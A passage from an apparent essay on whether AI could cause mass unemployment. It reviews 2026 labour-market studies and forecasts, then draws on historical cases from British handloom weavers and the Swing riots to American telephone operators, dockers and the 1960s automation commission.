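Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in the government's monthly household survey. They studied bachelor's degree holders aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment in this group did not rise significantly from the previous four summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

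Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to write software but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the exposed jobs in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu's method is also better at detecting a sudden jump in 2026 than a gap that has widened a little every year, because earlier summers already include some of the damage. The survey reaches fairly few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a modest rise.

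The results for workers of all ages conflict more directly. On 14 October, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported that its measures of AI use had no connection with employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). A month later, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, showed that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster.

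Kaymak and the Yale analysis probably disagree partly because they define exposure differently. Kaymak bases it on what AI can do, while the Yale analysis bases it on what people use AI for. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most on the jobs usually considered most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

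Researchers also disagree on whether AI affects jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for young workers but little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower real wage growth where people use Claude most, but no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The effect was largest among low-paid service workers, which is odd if AI is the cause, since AI is mainly a tool for office work. Some of the slowdown may be due to the end of the rapid pay rises that followed the pandemic.

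Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in Britain as well as the United States. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours among 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024, according to a summary by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were not yet in wide use then.

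Anthropic does use agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but the change in hiring is in the same direction as the change in the ADP data.

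### How fast jobs would have to disappear

Lebergott estimated that a quarter of the American labour force was unemployed in 1933. The labour force is now 170.5 million, so the same rate would mean 42.6 million unemployed people, 35.8 million more than in November 2026. For unemployment to reach that rate in four years, as it did after 1929, it would have to rise by about 745,000 people a month.

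This is a net figure, so if some displaced workers found other jobs, AI would have to displace many more people to have the same effect.

| Displaced workers who find other work | Jobs displaced in four years | Share of current jobs | Jobs displaced per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 million | 22% | 745,000 |
| Half | 72 million | 44% | 1.5 million |
| Three quarters | 143 million | 87% | 3 million |

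The table assumes that AI causes all the losses directly. If displaced workers' reduced spending eliminates one more job for every two lost to AI, AI would need to displace only two thirds as many workers to reach the same total. That is about 500,000 a month if nobody finds other work.

Ordinary turnover is much larger than any of these numbers. In September 2026 American employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, while 3.4 million quit, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). A net loss of 745,000 jobs a month would follow if layoffs rose by 47 per cent and hiring stayed the same, or if hiring fell by 14 per cent with no extra layoffs. In practice hiring would have to fall further, because people quit less when jobs are scarce. A depression could therefore begin without a wave of layoffs, so the weakness in hiring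 deserves attention.

Most of the economy's 5.4 million monthly hires replace somebody who has left, so it might not easily absorb another 745,000 people a month. Company payrolls grew by an average of only 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies that month, which would last about ten months if displaced workers could fill every one and no new vacancies appeared.

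Displacement so far has been much slower than this. The white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs averages about 36,000 a month over the three and a half years since April 2023. The upper estimate of 2 million missing jobs for young workers averages about 46,000 a month since November 2022. The two overlap, so adding them would count some jobs twice. Even if AI caused all of either shortfall, it would have displaced jobs at about a fifteenth of the pace needed for a depression.

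Displacement of 50,000 jobs a month is about a fifteenth of 745,000, but it would reach that level in about four years if it doubled every year. The payroll data show no such acceleration. The gap for young workers grew by nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025, and by slightly more than a third of a point a month over the following eleven months. But this record is short, and only about a fifth of American firms use AI, so its use could spread much further.

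### What forecasters expect

The July 2026 statement that Stiglitz and Bernanke signed has more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It mentions both possible large gains in living standards and the risk to jobs, but gives no unemployment rate or probability. Its warning depends on AI becoming much more capable and on firms then adopting it much faster than they adopted steam or electricity.

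Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. To reach 10 per cent by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise from November's level by about 240,000 a month. To reach 20 per cent, it would have to rise by about 650,000 a month. Displacement would have to become several times faster to reach even the lower figure.

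The forecast assumes that AI is, as Amodei put it in January 2026, a "general labor substitute for humans", meaning that it could also do the work that displaced people would turn to next. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, traces how Amodei's message has varied since. In May he suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. In June he again warned of large and lasting job losses.

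In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause a longer period of unemployment as bad as America's from 2009 to 2013. Berger does expect painful changes in particular jobs, one after another, over years and probably decades. The forecast depends more on slow, uneven adoption than on limits to what AI can do. Berger also notes that software developers, whose work AI has changed most, have grown as a share of American employment over the past year.

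Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Amodei's company, sees no significant effect on the American labour market so far. In July 2026 he wrote that unemployment would probably not be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". His main reason was that AI's abilities are uneven. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list included tasks that Claude did not handle, and people with more expertise got better results from it.

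That argument gives good reason to think occupations will survive, but weaker reason to think they will employ as many people. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, one person can do the work of ten, and employment stays the same only if customers want ten times as much. They might want that much more software, but companies would not need ten times as much payroll processing.

McCrory's forecast covers only twelve months, so it does not contradict a statement about the next ten years. According to a summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), signs that the forecast was going wrong would be expertise starting to matter less when people work with AI agents, and unemployment in highly exposed jobs starting to diverge from unemployment in other jobs. McCrory found no such divergence in jobs where people use Claude to automate many tasks. Kaymak has since reported one in occupations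 ranked by what AI could do, but found that it began in late 2022, so it looks more like a difference in measurement than a sudden turn for the worse.

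## Industrial Britain: riots, repression and late reform

Between about 1780 and 1870, machines wiped out several of Britain's largest trades while the economy as a whole kept growing. No other country has such a long record of adjusting to labour-saving technology, and many of the people hurt by the adjustment died before it was complete. The term "technological unemployment" came later, and writers before the twentieth century sometimes called the problem the "machinery question", according to *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025).

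### Hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women and children across the country spun yarn at home. A working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of women and children by about 1770. In a later talk with the same title, Schneider (2024) gave a lower estimate of up to 8 per cent of the whole population. Even that would be a far larger share than the better-known handloom weavers, who peaked at about 2 per cent. In *Stranded spinsters*, Schneider argues that historians neglected the spinners partly because they were nearly all women and children working at home with simple equipment.

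Low pay did not protect hand spinners from mechanisation. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found no "high wage economy" in hand spinning. Their finding challenges the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive, which gave inventors a reason to replace it.

Many former spinners took up weaving, but others found little to replace the lost work. *A historical episode of job destroying technology* examined the replies of 1,563 parishes to a Poor Law survey of the early 1830s. About 14 per cent reported no work for women and 34 per cent little or irregular work. Some mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. The survey cannot show how much work there would have been without the machines, but it does show that half a century after the machines arrived, the cotton boom had not created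 work for everyone.

### Handloom weavers

In the 1780s and 1790s, cheap machine-made yarn kept handloom weavers in demand, and some reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Acemoglu and Johnson put weavers' average weekly earnings at 20 shillings in 1806, just over 8 in 1820 and just over 6 in 1830. By the 1830s weavers were said to be working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. They had a reason to exaggerate when they asked Parliament for help, but unsympathetic observers also described their poverty.

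The power loom only partly explains the fall in weavers' pay. Most of the fall had happened by 1820, when Britain had about 14,150 power looms, up from 2,400 in 1813, and the early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. The number of weavers also rose, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, because weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Competition among them probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and better machines then kept pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a handloom weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

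Many handloom weavers stayed in their trade in 1820, although factory workers earned about 25 per cent more. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but weavers also had few alternatives. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people that year, machines had already taken over spinning, and the enclosure of common land made it harder to return to farming.

Mill owners also preferred women and children, who could be paid less and were easier to control. They made up most of the early factory workforce, and child labour rose among people born between 1791 and 1850. A handloom weaver's children might therefore earn wages in the industry that was ruining their father. The number of handloom weavers stayed near its peak until the early 1830s and then fell quickly. The statistician George Henry Wood's series shows about 43,000 left in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862, roughly sixty years after their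 pay began to fall.

### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. This lag in wages is called Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described English factory owners growing rich while their workers remained poor.

| Period | Growth in output per worker (% a year) | Growth in real wages (% a year) |
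|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen explains the pause through profits and investment. New technology could not raise output much without more mills, machines, houses and roads, because labour could not easily replace capital. Capital therefore became scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Over the same period, profits rose from about 20 to 40 per cent of national income, while labour's share fell from about 60 to 50 per cent.

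Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment came from owners. If p is the share of national income going to profits and r the share going to land rents, Allen's estimate of the share that was invested is

i = 0.196p + 0.138r.

If profits and rents each take 20 per cent of national income, investment is 6.7 per cent of national income. If profits rise to 40 per cent and rents fall to 10 per cent, investment rises to 9.2 per cent. The extra investment gradually increases the stock of capital. In Allen's account, this stock caught up with the new technology around the middle of the century, and wages then began to grow with productivity.

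Allen tested the explanation by simulating the economy from 1770 to 1913. He set up the model using the actual income shares of 1770 and 1860, so it had to match those years, but it also reproduced the timing of the pause, which he had not built in. When he removed population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. When he removed the faster technical progress, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise.

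The same mechanism helps explain why falling wages in large trades did not cause a depression. Owners invested much of their extra profit, which supported aggregate demand and created work. The mills also sold to foreign customers, so they did not depend on the spending of the weavers they displaced. Cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent in 1814–16.

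### The dispute over wages

Allen's wage figures come mainly from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. The economic historian Gregory Clark is more optimistic, largely because he uses a different consumer price index. Between 1770 and 1833, real wages rose by 21 per cent on Feinstein's figures and by 40 per cent on Clark's. Allen replies that an index combining the best parts of both is much closer to Feinstein's, and that even Clark's wage figures show a pause.

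Clark also thinks output grew more slowly than others estimate, which would mean workers gained more than owners. That claim depends on unusually high estimates of rents around 1800. Clark took them from new leases, and Allen points out that when prices are rising, new leases cost more than old ones.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, raises a more serious problem for Allen's explanation. Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of earnings, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of the things workers made fell relative to the prices of the things they bought. Suppose a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by 10 per cent. The weaver can buy no more bread, but the employer has to sell 11 per cent more cloth to pay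 the wage. Workers' living standards could therefore have stagnated without owners taking a much larger share of national income.

The dispute is therefore more about who received the gains than whether typical workers struggled in the early nineteenth century. Real wages also leave out living conditions. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

### Petitions, Luddites and soldiers

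Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but those protests faded as the growing cotton trade gave work to the people the machines displaced. The weavers had no such alternative, and at first they asked Parliament for help. In 1808 the House of Commons refused to set a minimum wage for them. In 1813 Parliament repealed an Elizabethan law that had allowed magistrates to fix wages. A committee heard the weavers' evidence in 1834 and 1835, but the Commons again rejected a bill to regulate their pay.

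Unions were no help either, because laws passed in 1799 and 1800 had banned them. The laws also banned agreements between employers, but the government did not enforce this against factory owners who agreed not to hire workers leaving other local employers.

In March 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began to smash knitting frames. They claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, so people called them Luddites. Knitting frames were not new, and the stocking makers mainly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods and paid low rates. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers broke machines that did threaten to replace them, and to Lancashire, where the attackers targeted power looms.

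The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected areas. A law of 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men for crimes connected with the Yorkshire attacks. The repression reduced machine-breaking but did nothing about low pay. By 1819 many weavers were demanding the vote. That August, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing more than a dozen in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

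### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest wave of unrest came from farm workers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, could provide up to half of a labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much grain, and with a water-powered one about ten times as much. From August 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England burned barns, broke machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. A poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

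In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers and a set of farm surveys for records of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

That gap could be misleading, because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830, although soil had made no clear difference to unrest before then. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, unless growing wheat made parishes more rebellious in some other way that first mattered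 in 1830.

The size of the effect is less certain. The soil comparison suggests that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, while a simple comparison of parishes gives less than 0.4. But the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the larger estimate falls to about 0.7 extra riots per actual machine.

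Machines seem to have provoked less rioting where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had been able to keep a cow or a few sheep. These results are only suggestive, because they do not use the soil comparison.

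Troops put down the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19. They also transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots took place between two general elections, so researchers can study their effect on politics. The Whigs favoured a limited extension of the vote and the Tories opposed it. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the results of the 1831 election, which was in effect a referendum on reform, with earlier voting in the same places.

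The average share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. In the basic comparison, each nearby riot raised that share by 0.47 percentage points. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points, or a third of the total rise. Aidt and Franck put the riots' contribution at about half. They found no effect from riots more than 50 kilometres away, and no link between the riots and the results of the 1830 election, which took place before them. This suggests that voters were reacting to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

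Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect using each constituency's distance from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, because unrest spread outwards along the roads. This estimate is much larger, at 2.5 points per riot. It implies a gain of 24 points in the average constituency, well above the total rise, so it probably overstates how far the riots changed the result.

Rural violence seems to have influenced voters more than sitting politicians. In March 1831, before the election, the Commons had passed an early stage of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (2019) finds that peaceful campaigning played an important part in that vote. Some members also acted in their own political interests. Urban unrest had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not.

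The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, despite the new Whig majority in the Commons. In May 1832 the government resigned and protests spread through the industrial towns. The king then promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way. The Reform Act gave seats to the growing industrial cities. It raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, but the farm labourers whose riots had helped bring about the reform did not get the vote.

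### Help for workers came late

The first major welfare law after the Reform Act made life harder for many of the poor. Parishes had long had a legal duty to relieve people in need, and many topped up low wages. An official inquiry into the Poor Law attributed 300 of the 410 Swing cases it examined to low wages and unemployment. Even so, the Poor Law of 1834 aimed to stop payments to able-bodied people living at home and instead offer them a place in a deliberately harsh workhouse. Many northern parishes kept paying relief at home because workhouses could not hold everyone who lost work in a slump.

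The first protections for factory workers covered children. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and provided inspectors to enforce the rules. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Parliament had lifted the ban on unions in 1824, but it restricted strikes again the next year, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871. Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867. In 1870 Parliament provided for schools in every district of England and Wales, though attendance did not become compulsory everywhere until 1880.

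### What finally raised wages

The timing of these reforms suggests that they did not start the recovery in wages. Real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before unions were secure. The timing fits Allen's explanation, in which capital caught up with technology. It also fits Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on new tasks, because railways and heavy industry were creating new kinds of work in those decades.

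Bargaining power may have mattered more after 1860, when wages grew faster than output per worker and workers' share of income rose. Cheap American grain and emigration also helped workers. Allen considers both secondary because his model produces rising wages without them, but the model fits the evidence less well after 1860.

Bootmaking shows how much easier it was to adjust once there were other jobs. A study of census records from 1851 to 1911 found that mechanisation eliminated 152,000 traditional bootmaking jobs and created 144,000 new ones, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Established bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. Women may have fared worse, since earlier, preliminary results in the Economic History Society's *Technological Unemployment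 in Victorian Britain* suggested that about 30,000 female bootmakers became unemployed.

### Did Britain's institutions fail?

By the three tests of institutional failure, Britain's financial institutions did much better during industrialisation than America's did in the 1930s. Britain had serious panics, including one in 1825 that closed dozens of banks, but none led to a years-long collapse in output. The state also survived, through a mixture of force and limited reform.

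The Poor Law covered the whole country, unlike American relief in 1930, and kept many people alive. But it could not replace a weaver's lost earnings, and its main reform in this period was designed to make relief less attractive.

The institutions that governed pay and political representation failed the workers whose trades were disappearing. The ban on unions weakened their bargaining position as their wages fell. Parliament repeatedly refused to protect their pay, and most of them could not vote. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 61 when Parliament passed the ten-hour law and 81 when urban working men won the vote.

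## American operators, dockers and the automation scare of the 1960s

In the twentieth century, machines took over several large American occupations without causing anything like the long misery of the British handloom weavers. Telephone operators and West Coast dockers are two well-documented cases. Unemployment fell in the 1960s, even though many Americans expected automation to go much further and cause permanent mass unemployment.

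### Telephone operators

In 1920 operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, about one in seven white women born in America around 1900 did the job at some point. Mechanical exchanges let callers dial numbers themselves, and between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed them one city at a time.

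*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the fact that cities switched to dialling at different times to study what happened to women's work. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not, allowing for differences in population. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

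Individual operators are hard to trace between censuses because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 operators for ten years, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

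Women who reached working age after the switch did better: their employment rate did not fall. Among young working women, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. The employment estimate is not precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs, though the growth of these other occupations makes one less likely.

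Employers seem to have found new uses for women who would otherwise have become operators, which is a form of reinstatement. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries in that city before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patients' notes, for example. Feigenbaum and Gross infer this reinstatement partly by ruling out other explanations. Cheaper or quicker calls do not explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

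The results cover the Depression years, so young women could apparently find other work even when the national economy was weak. In the cities where the slump was most severe, however, young women's employment fell after a switch, and the deeper the local slump, the worse the effect. Mechanised farms and concrete plants in the 1930s followed a similar pattern. New work did not appear automatically when machines displaced people, because employers also needed enough customers to make hiring worthwhile.

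The change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) traces mechanical switching back to the 1880s and explains that AT&T struggled to introduce it because nearly everything else the company did depended on the switchboards. Only 32 per cent of its telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last ones switched in 1978. Meanwhile the network grew and other businesses opened their own switchboards. The number of operators fell only from about 205,000 in 1930 to 194,000 in 1940, although the number of young women among them fell much further.

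### High schools

Many of the young women who became typists had more schooling than their mothers. American women born in 1890 had just over eight years of education on average, while those born in 1925 had nearly eleven, according to figures from the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite. Historians call this expansion of secondary education the high school movement.

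High schools prepared women for office work and also kept many teenagers out of the job market. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 20, the share with jobs fell from 45 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. The extra schooling was part of a wider change already under way and does not seem to have been a response to the lost jobs, since enrolment did not rise noticeably when a city's telephones switched to dialling. Britain did not have schools for every district until handloom weaving had almost disappeared.

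It is hard to say how much the schools helped. Cities that kept their operators were also sending more girls to high school, so comparing them with cities that switched cannot isolate the effect of education.

### The dockers' bargain

West Coast dockers negotiated over automation before most of it arrived. In the 1950s gangs of men still moved much of a ship's cargo by hand, and union rules limited the size of loads, set the number of men in a gang and could require dockers to handle the same goods more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) records how the shipping employers paid to be released from these rules.

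Employers gained the right to introduce machines and no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The minimum gang for ordinary cargo became eight men, not counting a gang boss, with four more for loading by hand. An employer who used machines for loading could therefore use a third fewer men. The agreement did not allow employers to raise output by overworking individual dockers.

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. If new methods left dockers with too little work, the fund would top up their weekly pay to what they would have earned for a guaranteed number of hours. It also paid for other benefits, including early retirement, which the union and the employers could jointly make compulsory.

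The guarantee did not apply if work fell because of a weak economy, so it protected dockers against losing work to machines but not against a depression. Payments would also shrink if the fund ran short. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered in 1960, which excluded casual workers and future recruits. *Mechanization on the Waterfront* (Carlsson and Stallone, 1996) describes the deal as a surrender to faster work that divided dockers into new ranks.

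Containers then removed much of the old gangs' work. A shipper could pack a container inland and a crane could lift it straight onto the ship, so dockers no longer had to handle the goods inside. Because the guarantee covered only existing members, employers could let the workforce shrink as men retired or left, without mass layoffs.

Growing trade offset some of the work that dockers lost to machines. According to the trade publication Air Freight News (2023), container traffic at West Coast ports rose sharply in the 1960s as trade with Asia grew. If machines halve the labour needed for each tonne of cargo but ports handle 50 per cent more cargo, total work falls by a quarter instead of a half.

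### The automation scare

American unemployment was about 3 per cent when the Korean War ended in 1953, but it settled at a higher level after each recession that followed. Computers were beginning to run assembly lines and do office work, and many people blamed them. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes a growing "automation panic".

The government's first major response was retraining. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) quotes a plan from the early 1960s to replace skills "made obsolete by automation and industrial change". In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for unemployed workers to take courses. The economist Orley Ashenfelter later used Social Security records to follow people who began classroom training in 1964. Their earnings had dipped just before they enrolled, so simply comparing their pay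 before and after would have exaggerated the benefits. His 1978 study still found modest gains, but for men they had shrunk by about half after five years.

Others thought retraining could not solve the problem because there would soon be too few jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on what it called "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* lists its main authors as W. H. Ferry, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. The committee argued that machines would produce more and more while needing fewer workers. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) warned that people needed jobs to earn the money to buy what the machines made. Einstein had made a similar argument in 1933. The memorandum proposed giving everyone an adequate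 income as a right, whether or not they worked.

Some critics still worried about automation while the economy boomed. Commentary's *Automation and the State* pointed out that output had grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Industries such as steel and cars were unlikely to increase their sales enough to rehire the workers they no longer needed.

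### The commission's answer

In August 1964 Congress created a commission to study the problem. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. The New York Review of Books noted that only two of the members were economists.

Their report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that weak growth in demand had caused the high unemployment. Technology mainly determined which people lost their jobs, while demand determined how many were unemployed and for how long. The commission's reasoning can be written as

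change in the unemployment rate ≈ p + n − h − g,

where p is the growth of output per hour, n the growth of the labour force, h the rate at which average working hours fall and g the growth of total output. Unemployment rises when output grows too slowly to employ a larger and more productive workforce.

For the late 1960s, the commission put p at 2.8 per cent a year, n at 1.9 per cent and h at 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Output therefore had to grow by at least 4.3 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. The labour force was growing more slowly then, and the commission calculated that an extra 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising.

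The commission accepted that technology was advancing faster. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year before 1947 and by 3.2 per cent since. But a major discovery still took about 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have a large economic effect. The commission therefore expected no sudden change in the next decade.

The commission did not think growth would help everyone. Coal mining had lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, leaving much of Appalachia in distress. New farm machines had pushed many Black workers into cities just as factories were cutting unskilled jobs. The commission proposed that the government act as an employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs.

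The commission also called for a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose incomes are too low to tax. Under existing welfare rules, a family typically lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar it earned, so it had little reason to work. If the government instead paid half the difference between a family's income and $3,000, a family earning $1,000 would receive $1,000. A family earning $2,000 would receive $500, so it would keep half of the extra $1,000 it earned. The commission estimated that the various proposals would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

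Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency. Two others, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, thought it said too little about the benefits of technology.

### Why the fear passed

Unemployment fell from 5.0 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent by the time the report appeared in February 1966. The government had cut taxes in 1964, and output was growing quickly. Productivity was still rising even as unemployment fell. If automation had been the main cause of the earlier unemployment, more spending should not have reduced it so easily.

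This is strong evidence against the memorandum's account of the early 1960s, although military spending on the Vietnam War was also adding to demand by 1965. The commission warned against relying on war to keep people employed. The recovery also could not disprove a prediction about much more capable machines, because the commission looked only ten years ahead.

By the same formula, if AI raised output per hour by 8 per cent a year while the labour force and working hours stayed the same, output would have to grow by 8 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. That is nearly twice the rate needed in the late 1960s, according to the commission's figures. Shorter working hours could reduce the growth needed.

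### What made adjustment easier

Strong demand seems to have been the most important condition. When it was missing, as in the cities the Depression hit hardest, the loss of operators' jobs did reduce employment. The slow spread of new machines helped too, because fewer people needed new jobs at any one time and many occupations could shrink through retirement and turnover.

Would-be operators could also get other jobs. Office work was expanding, paid about as well, and required skills that many of them had learned at school. This is the least reassuring part of the comparison with AI, because typing, record-keeping and other office tasks are among those AI does best. Restaurant work is less exposed to AI but usually pays less.

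Bargaining power affected who bore the losses more than whether the economy adjusted. The dockers controlled work rules that employers badly wanted to change, so they could demand a share of the savings. The operators had little bargaining power because company-run unions had replaced their independent ones by the early 1920s. A 1933 government report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross found that telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the operators they displaced. Of 78 former operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, many at lower pay.

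## Factory towns since the 1980s: robots and Chinese imports

Many American factory towns that have lost jobs since the 1980s have struggled for much longer than the cities that automated their telephone exchanges. Economists have studied two causes of these job losses in detail, industrial robots and Chinese imports.

Imports are useful evidence about automation because they eliminated jobs quickly and in places that researchers can identify. Like machines, they replace local labour with something cheaper. But imports are probably harder on a town than robots, because a factory that loses its customers to imports may close. A factory that automates usually stays open, so it still employs some people and buys from local suppliers.

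### Robots in the United States

An industrial robot works without an operator and can switch between manual tasks such as welding and packing. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared their effects across commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work.

They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they predicted its exposure from its industries. In simplified form,

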